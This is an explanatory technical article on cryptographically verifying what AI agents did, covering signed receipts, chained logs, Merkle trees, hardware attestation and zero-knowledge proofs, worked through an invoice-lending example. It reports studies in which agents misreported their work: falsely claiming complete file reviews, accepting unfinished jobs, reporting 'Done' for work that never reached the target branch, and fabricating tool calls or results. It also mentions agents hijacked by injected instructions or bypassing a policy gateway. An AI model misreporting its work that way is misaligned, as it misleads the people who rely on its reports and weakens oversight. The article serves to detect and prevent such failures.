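# Cryptographic Verification of AI Agents' Completed Work: Signature Chains, Hardware Attestation and Zero-Knowledge Proofs

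## What can be proved about an agent's finished work

Cryptographic verification of agent work checks what an AI agent did when the person relying on its report cannot inspect the data, the model or the machine. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. The verification methods come from older parts of computer security and include digital signatures, tamper-evident logs, processors that can report which software they have loaded, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Each method supports a particular claim about the finished work, usually narrower than the reader of a report would like.

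### A count of overdue invoices

A lender has advanced money to a company against its invoices. Old invoices make poor security, so the lender wants to know how many of the borrower's 10,000 invoices are unpaid after 90 days. The borrower will not hand over the invoices because they name customers and prices, so it runs an agent on its own machine. A fixed script pairs invoices with incoming payments and resolves 9,600 of the invoices. The other 400 have garbled references or part payments. The agent checks these by consulting a language model that another company hosts and asking a web service at the borrower's bank whether particular payments arrived. It then reports that 37 invoices are unpaid after 90 days.

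The lender is the verifier, the party that decides whether to rely on the report. The borrower is the operator, which controls the machine and the software and has a reason to prefer a low number. The company hosting the language model is the model provider, and the bank is the tool provider.

The borrower could falsify nearly everything. It could change dates in the ledger before the agent starts, alter the script, edit the logs afterwards, or type "37" into the report without running anything. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for authenticating what agents produce, calls this party the host and treats it as the main adversary. The host can swap models, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and disclose only the results it likes. The paper assumes that the host cannot break standard cryptography or corrupt the outside services.

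That last assumption may be wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentProv* that a provider may silently substitute, compress or wrap the model it advertises to save money. Some resellers appear to do this. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These resellers were grey-market services, so the figures are a poor guide to established providers, and a fingerprint test gives only probabilistic evidence. Still, the borrower in the example could be honest and not know which model read its 400 difficult invoices.

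The bank could return a stale or wrong payment status, or later deny having returned it. Even the lender can gain by lying. If the borrower sends an unsigned "37", the lender can later claim it received "137" and call in the loan.

### The trace and the final report

Grigor and colleagues define an agent as a pair: a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools it may call. At each step the core reads the transcript so far and produces some text together with a set of tool calls. The results join the transcript and the loop repeats. The execution trace is the ordered list of these steps, which they write as

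τ = ((y₀, T₀), (y₁, T₁), …, (yₙ, Tₙ)),

where yⱼ is the model's text at step j and Tⱼ holds the tool calls of that step, each one a triple of tool, input and result. In the invoice job one step might contain the model's remark that invoice 4,112 looks half paid, a call to the bank's service with a payment reference, and the bank's reply that no second payment arrived. The script is a tool too, although it runs on the borrower's own machine.

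The completion artifact is the result the borrower hands over when the job ends, plus any evidence attached to it. At minimum, it is just the result, the number 37, with no evidence.

An agent's result alone would be weak evidence even if every company involved were honest, because agents misdescribe their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though seeing a single distinctive line of a file counted as touching it. In 409 of those 774 incomplete runs, the agent ended by explicitly claiming to have read everything, and in another 213 it did not mention the files it had skipped. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed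 planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

Letting the agent check its own result does not reliably help. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents had to judge whether jobs had reached an agreed state by a deadline. They accepted 21 of the 23 jobs that had not done so. In 20 of those 21, the agent had looked at the result at least once before reporting.

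Smyth and colleagues could catch the false reports because their own test software captured every tool call. The lender has no such copy. The trace of the invoice job is on the borrower's machine, where the borrower can rewrite it, and it contains invoices the borrower wants to keep private. The lender therefore needs a way to verify facts about the trace without having a copy of it.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

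Four pieces of cryptography recur in nearly every scheme for doing this.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the lender receives the hash of the invoice file on Monday, the borrower cannot pass off a changed file as the same one on Friday.

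To create a digital signature, the borrower signs a message with a secret private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterward. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party, so the signatory cannot easily disown it. This resolves the dispute over "137", because the lender does not have the borrower's private key and so cannot forge the borrower's signature on a message containing that number. The lender still needs to know that the public key belongs to the borrower. If the private key is stored on the borrower's machine, any program or employee with access to it can sign. A valid signature therefore links the message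 to the borrower but does not show whether the agent had any part in it.

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A plain hash fails to hide data that is easy to guess. Suppose the borrower sends the lender the hash of its count, meaning to disclose the count next week. There are only 10,001 possible answers, from 0 to 10,000, and a laptop can quickly hash them all and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string r and publish c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function and m is the message. To open the commitment, the borrower reveals r and m, and the lender recomputes c. The random string hides the message until then, and the hash prevents the borrower from substituting a different one. Commitments also work for much larger data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model owner publishing a commitment to the model's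 weights, the billions of numbers that define it, so that later proofs can refer to that exact model while the weights stay secret.

A Merkle tree lets someone commit to many items at once and later reveal one of them. Suppose a borrower has four invoices, d0 to d3. The borrower hashes each invoice to get a, b, c and d, the bottom row of the tree. The borrower then hashes a and b together to get g, c and d together to get h, and finally g and h together to get the root, k, at the top. The borrower gives the lender only k and the number of invoices.

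If the lender asks for invoice d2, the borrower sends it with two hashes, d and g. The lender hashes the invoice to get c, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with k. A match shows that d2 was among the four invoices when the borrower made the commitment, and the lender has not read the other three. The tree follows the layout in the RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard for public logs of website certificates. The standard also puts a marker byte in front of each pair before hashing so that nobody can present an inner node as an item. Unlike certificates, invoices are private, so the borrower should add a random string to each one before hashing it. Otherwise the lender could guess the contents of d3 and check each guess against d.

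The proof stays small as the tree grows, because each extra level doubles the number of items the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Proving that a given invoice is in a file of 10,000 takes at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

### Six claims that are easy to confuse

A lender who receives "37" with some cryptographic evidence attached may believe any of the following:

1. This party said it.
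2. The record was not edited.
3. This program or model produced it.
4. The inputs were genuine.
5. Nothing relevant was left out.
6. The result is right.

Suppose the true number of overdue invoices under the loan agreement is 52. Fifteen of them can go missing in a different way at each point on the list, even if all the earlier claims are true.

A valid signature from the borrower on the report and the log behind it shows that the borrower made the statements in them, and the borrower cannot plausibly deny it. But the signature protects the record only from the moment of signing. The agent's log ended on "52" on Monday evening, and on Tuesday morning an employee changed it to "37" and then signed it, so the signature still verifies.

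To close that gap, the borrower could send the lender a hash of the log after every step, as the agent works. Nobody could then edit the log on Tuesday without the lender noticing. The log records that version 3 of the matching script returned 37, but software on the borrower's machine wrote that entry and could have done so without running the script. Allen and colleagues argue that putting AI records on a blockchain doesn't make them trustworthy for the same reason, since an entry that model X received input Y and returned Z doesn't prove that X ever ran. The resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited are an example, because a customer's log would record the model's advertised name even if a different model had run.

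Suppose the lender has proof that the agreed script ran and that the agreed model read the 400 unclear invoices, but the borrower changed the dates on fifteen overdue invoices the night before. The script correctly processes the file it is given and counts 37 overdue invoices. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity (the program really ran on this input) from data integrity (the program really fetched its data from the stated source), and they point out that data can be wrong even when its source is guaranteed.

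Of the six claims, this is the one that has recently hurt invoice lenders the most. In January 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of two former executives of First Brands, a car-parts supplier that had gone bankrupt the previous September (*First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*). Prosecutors allege that the two directed employees to give financiers invoices that were fake, inflated or already pledged to someone else. Both men are presumed innocent. An examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court investigated how the scheme could have worked, as Global Trade Review reported in *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*. Lenders in North America bought the debts based on spreadsheets that the company had prepared by hand, and typically never saw the invoices themselves.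 Witnesses told the examiner that banks in Europe often drew the data directly from a company's accounting system, which would have revealed discrepancies quickly.

No agent was involved, but the same lesson applies to agents. Even with a flawless proof that a script had added up those spreadsheets correctly, the lenders would have received a total based on false figures. The European arrangement changed where the figures came from. That helps less when the accounting system itself belongs to the borrower, which is why the bank's replies matter in the invoice job. The bank has less reason to lie about who has paid.

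A file can mislead the lender even when every input is genuine. Suppose each invoice is real and correctly dated, and every reply came from the bank, but before the job started the borrower replaced fifteen overdue invoices with fifteen paid ones from an earlier year. The file still contains 10,000 invoices, and any that the lender asks to see will pass inspection. The Merkle root doesn't reveal the swap, because it commits the borrower only to the file it chose to hash. Auditors have long treated this as a separate question. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) borrows their distinction between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the record includes every event. The paper gives the example of a signed log that passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows that four went out. Pledging one invoice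 to two lenders is an awkward variant, because the invoice is genuine and the borrower's file may be complete, but the other pledge is recorded in another lender's books.

In the final case, all the invoices are included, and the script, the model, the dates and the bank's replies are all as they should be. The answer is still 37, because the script counts its 90 days from the date payment is due, while the loan agreement counts from the invoice date. Fifteen invoices are past 90 days by the agreement's count but not by the script's. Nobody lied and nothing malfunctioned. The model could also misread an invoice, and proving that a particular model read it would not show that it read it correctly. There are plenty of real cases involving coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests,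 pushed its work and reported "Done". It had done all of that, but the pull request its user had asked about tracked a different branch, so the work never arrived there. Overstated success of this general kind made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

The claims on the list don't all depend on the ones above them. An anonymous note with no evidence could still give the correct number, 52. The lender cares mainly about the last claim, and the other five are reasons to believe it that become weak when one of them is missing. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) divides the evidence differently, into who an agent is, who gave it authority, what it executed, and what an auditor can trace afterwards. Authority matters a great deal when an agent spends someone's money, but it matters less to this lender, who will hold the borrower to the number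 whichever program the borrower used.

### Matching mechanisms to claims

Signatures and hashes show who said something and whether it has changed since. Proving what a machine did requires more complex tools. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner, and it can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it loaded. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the attestation also carries a hash of the user's input and the agent's response, which ties that response to a particular program. A zero-knowledge proof can establish a similar link with mathematics instead of hardware. The borrower would show that the agreed script returns 37 when run on the invoices under root k, without disclosing any of them. The proof's value depends on soundness, the property that a false statement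 passes the check only with negligible probability.

Web proofs can authenticate the bank's replies by showing that a named web service returned particular data over an encrypted connection. An ordinary connection gives the borrower no such proof because, as Allen and colleagues explain, the encryption protocol that websites use does not sign the data it carries.

None of these tools on its own can detect an invoice that the borrower never put in the file. Zhao and colleagues argue that a verifier needs a record that the party under examination does not write. Whether 37 is the right answer depends on what the two sides meant by the question, so they need to agree in advance on an acceptance condition, which is a test for the finished job. If that condition included the loan agreement's rule for counting days, a script that counted from the wrong date would fail it.

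| Mechanism | Claims it addresses | What the borrower could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | This party said it; the record was not edited after signing | Edit the log first and sign it afterwards |
| Signature chain (signed records, each containing the hash of the one before), with a recent hash in the lender's hands | This party said it; the record was not edited after the lender received the hash | Log a run of the script that never took place |
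| Commitment or Merkle root | The record was not edited after the commitment | Commit to a ledger with false dates |
| Hardware attestation | This program produced it | Feed the genuine program a false ledger |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This program or model produced it, from the committed inputs | Commit to false inputs before proving anything |
| Web proof | The inputs were genuine, in the sense that the bank sent them | Show only the favourable replies |
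| Record kept by an independent party | Nothing relevant was left out, within what that party can see | Act where that party keeps no record |
| Check against an acceptance condition | The result is right, as the condition defines it | Exploit whatever the condition fails to mention |

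## Signed receipts and chained logs

Signed receipts and signature chains make the borrower's log of the invoice job better evidence for the lender. A receipt is a signed record of one step, such as a tool call. A signature chain puts the hash of each receipt into the next one, so later edits can be detected. Both need little computation and use decades-old cryptography. How much the lender can learn from them depends mainly on who holds the signing key.

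### One receipt, field by field

At some point the agent asks the bank's service whether a second payment arrived for invoice 4,112, and the bank replies that none did. A receipt for this call could have six fields:

| Field | Content for this call | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Payment lookup | Identifies the service the agent called |
| Input hash | Hash of the payment reference | Fixes the question without revealing it |
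| Output hash | Hash of the bank's reply | Fixes the answer without revealing it |
| Time | Monday, 18:09 | Places the call within the job |
| Previous hash | Hash of the whole receipt before this one | Fixes the order of the records |
| Signature | Signature over the other five fields | Shows which key holder vouches for them |

The bank's reply has few possible values, so the borrower should add a random string before hashing it, as with the invoices in the Merkle tree. Both sides also have to hash identical bytes. If one program writes the fields in alphabetical order and another in order of arrival, the same facts give unrelated hashes. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a receipt system for agents that avoids this by sorting the fields and rejecting numerical values, such as infinity, that different programs may write differently.

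The time on a receipt is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the signer's clock, which the borrower can set. If the lender receives the receipt's hash at 19:00, the receipt must have existed by then. To rule out a receipt prepared before the job started, the lender can send a random number at the start and require the first receipt to include it.

Several receipt systems use an HMAC, a short tag computed from the record and a secret key, instead of a signature. Checking the tag requires the same key that made it, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. The lender would need the key to verify the borrower's HMACs, and once the lender had it, either side could have written any receipt. HMACs therefore work well within one organisation but poorly when two organisations dispute a record.

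### A chain of three records

Suppose the invoice job leaves only three records. Record 1 covers the matching script, record 2 the bank's reply about invoice 4,112, and record 3 the final count. Record 1 has no predecessor, so its previous-hash field holds a fixed value such as a row of zeros. Record 2 contains the hash of record 1, and record 3 contains the hash of record 2.

On Tuesday the borrower decides that the bank should have reported a second payment. Which check fails depends on how thorough the borrower is:

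| What the borrower changes | First check to fail |
|---|---|
| The stored reply only | The reply no longer matches the output hash in record 2 |
| The reply and the output hash | The signature on record 2 |
| The same, with a new signature on record 2 | The previous hash in record 3 no longer matches record 2 |
| The same, with record 3 updated and signed again | None, unless someone else has kept the old hash of record 3 |

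A stranger without the key can't get past the second row. The borrower has the key, so it can reach the last row in a fraction of a second, even if the chain has a million records. To change only the final count, the borrower needs to rewrite just one record, because nothing follows record 3.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event in the log. Adding Merkle trees over batches of events detected those too, because the altered event no longer matched the tree. But someone who can rewrite the log can also rebuild the tree, and this goes undetected unless a copy of the original root is stored outside the machine. The chain and the trees also could not detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally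 consistent versions of the history and shows a different one to each verifier. The recorder detected forks only after it had published its roots.

### Leaving the latest hash with an outside party

Anchoring means publishing the latest hash or leaving it with someone who will keep it. In the invoice job, the lender can keep it. The borrower should sign the hash so that the lender cannot later produce a different one and accuse the borrower of tampering.

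The Flight Recorder is built for a harder case, in which two companies fall out over an agent's action without having agreed beforehand on a neutral record-keeper. It groups events into batches, 100 at a time in the main tests, and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, the value it publishes is

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each published value depends on the one before, so removing a whole batch also leaves a visible break. The values go to a public blockchain, which stores 32 bytes for each root, a pointer back to the previous one and none of the log's content.

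Bindschaedler and colleagues compare this with a signed digest, a public transparency log and a timestamping authority, which signs hashes together with the time it received them. All three require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed. The lender and the borrower can name a log or timestamping authority in their contract, so a blockchain would add little.

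Each event in the Flight Recorder has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had consulted, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. The structure also helps investigators find relevant entries. In one simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in real investigations.

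Ordinary logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, while the full recorder took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. About one event in a hundred, the one that closes a batch, took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. Most of the test data was synthetic, but a replay of 38 events from real coding-agent runs showed the same pattern. If each of the 400 unclear invoices led to two recorded actions, the 800 events would need about 410 kilobytes of storage and about 38 milliseconds of computing at the median rate.

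Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. At those rates, the invoice job would cost about two cents or $55. Larger batches are cheaper but leave more records exposed. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history before a batch of 100 is anchored.

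The design assumes that the machine kept accurate records until someone compromised it, and it protects only what the recorder wrote before then. A borrower who is dishonest from the start can write a false record at 18:09 and anchor it on schedule. Anchoring does stop the borrower from waiting until Tuesday, seeing the total and then choosing which records to change.

### Disclosing one record and hiding the rest

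The lender may want to see one bank reply without receiving the other customers' records. To check record 5 of 800 against the final hash of a plain chain, the lender needs all 795 later records, or at least their fixed fields. If the records are in a Merkle tree instead, the borrower sends record 5 and at most ten hashes (320 bytes).

The Flight Recorder separates an event's content from the short record that goes into the tree. The short record contains a hash of the content, along with the tool name and the time. The recorder encrypts the content and stores it elsewhere, with a different key for each event. It derives these keys in two steps:

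Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch t), then kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i),

where HKDF is a standard function for deriving new keys from a secret. For a single bank reply, the borrower hands over one event key. The lender decrypts the reply, hashes it, compares the result with the hash in the short record, and follows the Merkle path to the anchored value. The event key reveals nothing about any other key. The batch key opens every event in its batch, so a court order for that key would undo the arrangement.

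Tool names and times stay readable throughout, which alone would reveal a lot in some businesses. The borrower must also keep the stored replies. If it loses them, the anchor proves that a log existed but cannot recover its contents.

### Authority passed from user to agent to sub-agent

A job may involve more than one agent. For example, the borrower's finance director might start the invoice job, and the main agent might hand the bank queries to a sub-agent. The bank will want to know that the sub-agent's authority comes from the director. Many services handle permissions with OAuth, a standard under which an authorization server issues a program an access token that specifies what the program may do. An agent can exchange its token for a new one to call the next service, but the existing standard doesn't specify how to preserve and check the record of who delegated authority to whom.

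Engineers have submitted several proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. One family of drafts separates three kinds of evidence, which Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*. An actor chain records who delegated to whom. An intent chain records the content that each agent or filter received and produced. An inference chain holds a hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof as evidence that the claimed model did the computation.

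The companion draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), requires each agent to sign the hashes of its input and output. Each output hash must equal the next entry's input hash, so a change between two stages breaks the match. The name "intent chain" is a little misleading, since the entries contain hashes of content and nothing about anyone's purposes. The motivating case is a dispute in which agent A produces a harmful instruction, a filter fails to catch it, agent B acts on it, and A's operator says the filter must have inserted it. A's signature on its own output settles the dispute, as long as nobody else had A's key. The matching rule suits a pipeline in which each stage feeds the next, but it fits the invoice job badly because the main agent combines hundreds of separate bank replies into one count.

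The newest draft on actor chains, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026), offers "declared" and "verified" versions. In a declared chain, the bank trusts the authorization server to report the path accurately. In a verified chain, each agent also signs its own step, so an auditor can later check that a particular agent took part.

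*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records what each party may do as well as who took part. Each hand-over states the limits on the recipient's access, which can only stay the same or narrow. If the director lets the main agent read payments, that agent can give the sub-agent access to a single account but not the power to make payments. The authorization server signs each hand-over, and the delegating agent can optionally sign too. When both sign, neither can invent a hand-over alone.

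An agent can also gain authority by picking up a new tool while it is running, and its credentials normally stay valid. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) describes certificates that include a hash of the agent's complete tool list, so a new tool invalidates the certificate until a person or organisation approves it. In the simpler version, verification takes about 97 microseconds.

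None of these IETF drafts is a standard, and the intent and inference drafts expired in September 2026. Even a finished standard would answer only part of the lender's question. A valid delegation chain shows that the sub-agent was allowed to query the bank, but not whether it did so or what the bank replied.

### Signed provenance for software builds

Software developers have worked on a similar problem for longer. Someone who downloads a program usually cannot tell whether it came from the published source code or an intruder changed it on the way. Three projects deal with different parts of this problem.

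With in-toto, a project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps of a build and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record that identifies its input and output files by their hashes. The user's software then compares the records with the layout. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far to trust such records. Build level 1 requires a record of the build, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the developer's build steps. Sigstore makes signing easier by letting a developer log in with an existing account and receive a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The developer then signs the software, and a public log records the signature.

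All this works unchanged when an agent's result is code. A hosted service can build the agent's commit and sign a record linking the finished program to that commit, just as it would for a person's commit. Tool calls lack an equivalent. According to *Notarized Agents* (2026), no current draft from the IETF's working group on supply-chain transparency covers AI agents' tool calls.

Build provenance has the same limit as other signed records. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes postmark-mcp, a package of tools for agents that had 15 clean releases before its publisher added code to steal email. Perfect provenance for the malicious release would have correctly traced it to the same publisher. The SLSA rule most worth copying for agents is that the process under examination should not be able to use the key that signs its record.

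### Receipts against invented tool results

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) applies that rule to language models. It addresses false reports by assistants, such as claiming to have found three emails from Alice when the search found one or when the assistant never searched.

In Basu's system, NabaOS, the model cannot run a tool itself. It sends a request to the runtime, the software around the model. The runtime calls the tool, writes a receipt with an HMAC, and gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's number. The model has no access to the HMAC key. The model then writes its answer and labels the support for each claim: direct tool output, an inference from it, a comparison, an outside source, an empty search result, or no evidence. Basu took these categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge.

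A checking program then looks up the receipts the model cites. If one doesn't exist, the model invented the call. The receipts also store the number of results and selected facts, such as names and dates, so if the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the model misstated the result. Basu writes that the HMAC protects the result count, but the formula printed in the paper leaves out both the count and the facts. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change a 3 to a 5 and the tag would still verify. The receipts also have no previous-hash field, so deleting one leaves no broken link.

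Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, 1,200 with an inserted error and 600 without one. The strongest alternative was a small classifier that checks the response for statistical signs of fabrication.

| Inserted error | NabaOS detected | Classifier detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
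| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Source the model never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and 12 milliseconds of added delay. But the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their individual rates, which is about 87%. Either figure is far higher than the classifier's. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught 45% of the errors and took three to five seconds. The tools in these scenarios were simulated, and Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones. Detecting an inference presented as fact also depends partly on the model labelling its claims honestly.

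When an outside agent makes its own tool calls, the runtime cannot write receipts for them. NabaOS instead fetches the cited web pages again, repeats calculations and compares sources, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds.

Basu objects that zero-knowledge proofs take minutes per query, need specialised hardware, and don't check whether an answer matches what the tools returned. A proof can show that a particular model produced the answer, but a model can run perfectly and still make up an email. Receipts allow that check. The argument is convincing for a personal assistant, where the user trusts the runtime and worries about the model. Basu also says the two methods could be combined.

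The lender is in a different position because the borrower owns the runtime. NabaOS would help an honest borrower catch its own agent inventing a bank reply and send the lender a more accurate number. It would not protect the lender from a dishonest borrower, who has the key and can make a receipt for any reply.

### Who holds the key

Public-key signatures have the same weakness. If the borrower's runtime invents a bank reply, signs a receipt for it and anchors the hash on time, every check in the three-record example passes. To stop this, someone other than the borrower has to sign.

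Letting an agent hold its own signing key is the weakest arrangement. Anyone who can steer the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, may be able to make it sign. Storing the key in a separate chip prevents theft, but a hijacked program can still request signatures from the chip. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) therefore puts a trusted layer of software between the agent and the chip. Each tool call must carry a token that lists the agent's permitted actions, its quota, an expiry time and the user's original request.

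Keeping the signing key in the runtime, as NabaOS does, stops the model from forging receipts. *Epistemic Guard* moves signing into a separate process, and its library has no function for signing the model's own prose. But all its signing keys come from one master seed, which the operator holds, so the operator could still forge receipts. *Notarized Agents* points out that the key is also on the operator's side in Agent Receipts, an open specification in which the agent platform signs.

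Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, moves the key and the log off the agent's machine. It checks each tool call against a policy that the agent can neither read nor change, and adds the decision to a hash chain. In tests of 15 models on eight attack scenarios, the models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, excluding one model that completed only half of the scenarios. The gateway blocked every dangerous call that the models failed to refuse, taking at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. The perfect score is unsurprising because the policy forbade the caller to use those tools, but it is useful that the outcome no longer depended on the model.

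The gateway's log has two gaps as evidence of completed work. By default, the gateway allows or denies a call but does not carry it out, so its log records the agent's permission to query the bank but not the bank's response. The agent may also bypass the gateway. When Kodathala left two agent runtimes' built-in tools switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action without consulting the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and access keys only on the gateway, so that a call that bypasses it cannot log in anywhere.

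Who runs the gateway also matters. Kodathala's design protects an organisation from its own deceived agent. It uses HMACs, which Kodathala notes do not give third parties the proof that a public-key signature would. If the borrower runs the gateway, it can still rewrite log entries made since the last outside anchor. Having an independent firm run the gateway would prevent this, but the firm would see queries that the borrower wants to keep private.

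Model providers could sign too. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four vendors sign the tool calls their models request. The signatures let the provider confirm that nobody altered a call, but outsiders cannot verify where the call came from. The signatures also don't cover the tool's answer.

The bank is the best signer for its own replies. *Notarized Agents*, which proposes receipts attested by the receiving side, reports that a later version of Agent Receipts lets the tool's server sign its responses with its own key. The borrower could then hide a reply but not invent or alter one. The obstacle is adoption, because every bank, supplier and web service that agents use would have to start signing.

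| Key holder | What a valid receipt rules out | Who could still sign a false one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Edits by anyone without the key | The borrower, or anyone who can steer the agent |
| The agent's runtime | A tool call that the model invented | The borrower |
| A gateway run by the borrower | A record forged by a hijacked agent | The borrower |
| A gateway run by an outside firm | A false account by the borrower of traffic that passed through the gateway | The outside firm |
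| The bank | A bank reply that the borrower invented or altered | The bank |

The matching script is harder to cover with a signed receipt. It resolved 9,600 of the 10,000 invoices, but it runs on the borrower's machine, so the borrower is the tool provider. No outside party sees the script run, so none can honestly sign a receipt for its output. One way to get a signature that the borrower does not control is to move the signing key into a trusted execution environment, where only a known program can use it.

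## Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the borrower run the matching script where the borrower's other software cannot interfere, and the processor signs an attestation for the lender. The attestation key is stored in the hardware, and the borrower cannot access it unless the hardware's security is broken.

Servers mostly provide this as a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the software that manages it, the hypervisor, can normally read and change everything inside. In two widely used designs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the hypervisor can read only encrypted memory, and the hardware detects attempts to tamper with it. The hypervisor can still stop the machine at any time. A borrower can use this to stop an unfavorable count, but the lender then gets no report rather than a false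 one.

Cloud customers usually want confidential machines to keep their data secret from the cloud company. The lender wants to know that the borrower did not interfere with the count or forge the statement of which program produced it.

### From a published program to a signed result

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how attestation works on AMD's processors. Intel's version differs mostly in names and firmware details.

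The two sides first agree on a program and publish its source code. The lender builds the program from that source and calculates its expected measurement, a hash of the software as loaded. This works only if separate builds of the same source produce identical bytes, since even a different timestamp inside one file changes the hash.

When the borrower starts the machine, a small security processor on the AMD chip hashes the software page by page as it enters memory. Each new value depends on the one before:

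mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(pageᵢ) ‖ aᵢ),

where H is the hash function SHA-384, mᵢ is the value after page i, and aᵢ records the page's address, type and access permissions. The last value is the measurement. Changing one byte changes it, and so does loading the same pages in a different order. In a typical set-up it covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, the initial files and the start-up settings. It does not cover files that the machine opens later. The matching script must therefore be among the initial files, or some measured code must check the script's hash before running it.

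The program then does the job. It reads the invoice file, builds a Merkle tree over it with root k, and counts 37 overdue invoices. To tie that number to itself, the program asks the security processor for a report, which has room for 64 bytes of the program's choosing. The program fills them with

d = SHA-512(n ‖ k ‖ 37),

where n is a random number that the lender sent at the start, to rule out an old report.

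The security processor signs the whole report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture. The key differs for each chip and firmware version. AMD's root key signs a key for the processor family, and the family key signs a certificate for the individual chip, so the lender can trace the signature back to AMD. The lender should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because someone on the network could substitute a fake. It should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. Intel's processors add a step. The processor first protects the report with a secret tag, and a separate Intel program then checks the tag and adds a signature that outsiders can verify.

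| Part of the report | What the lender compares it with | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | AMD's root key | Software invented the report |
| Measurement | The value calculated from the published source | The borrower ran a different program |
| The program's 64 bytes | The hash of n, k and 37 | The report belongs to another job, or the borrower changed the count |
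| Debug setting | Off | The host may have been able to look inside |
| Firmware version | The lender's minimum | A known flaw may still be open |

The hardware signs any 64 bytes that the program supplies, without checking the number. To connect the result to the program's work, the lender relies on the published code, which it can read to confirm that the program hashes the actual count. A dishonest program could supply the hash of "37" without counting anything, but its measurement would differ from that of the published program.

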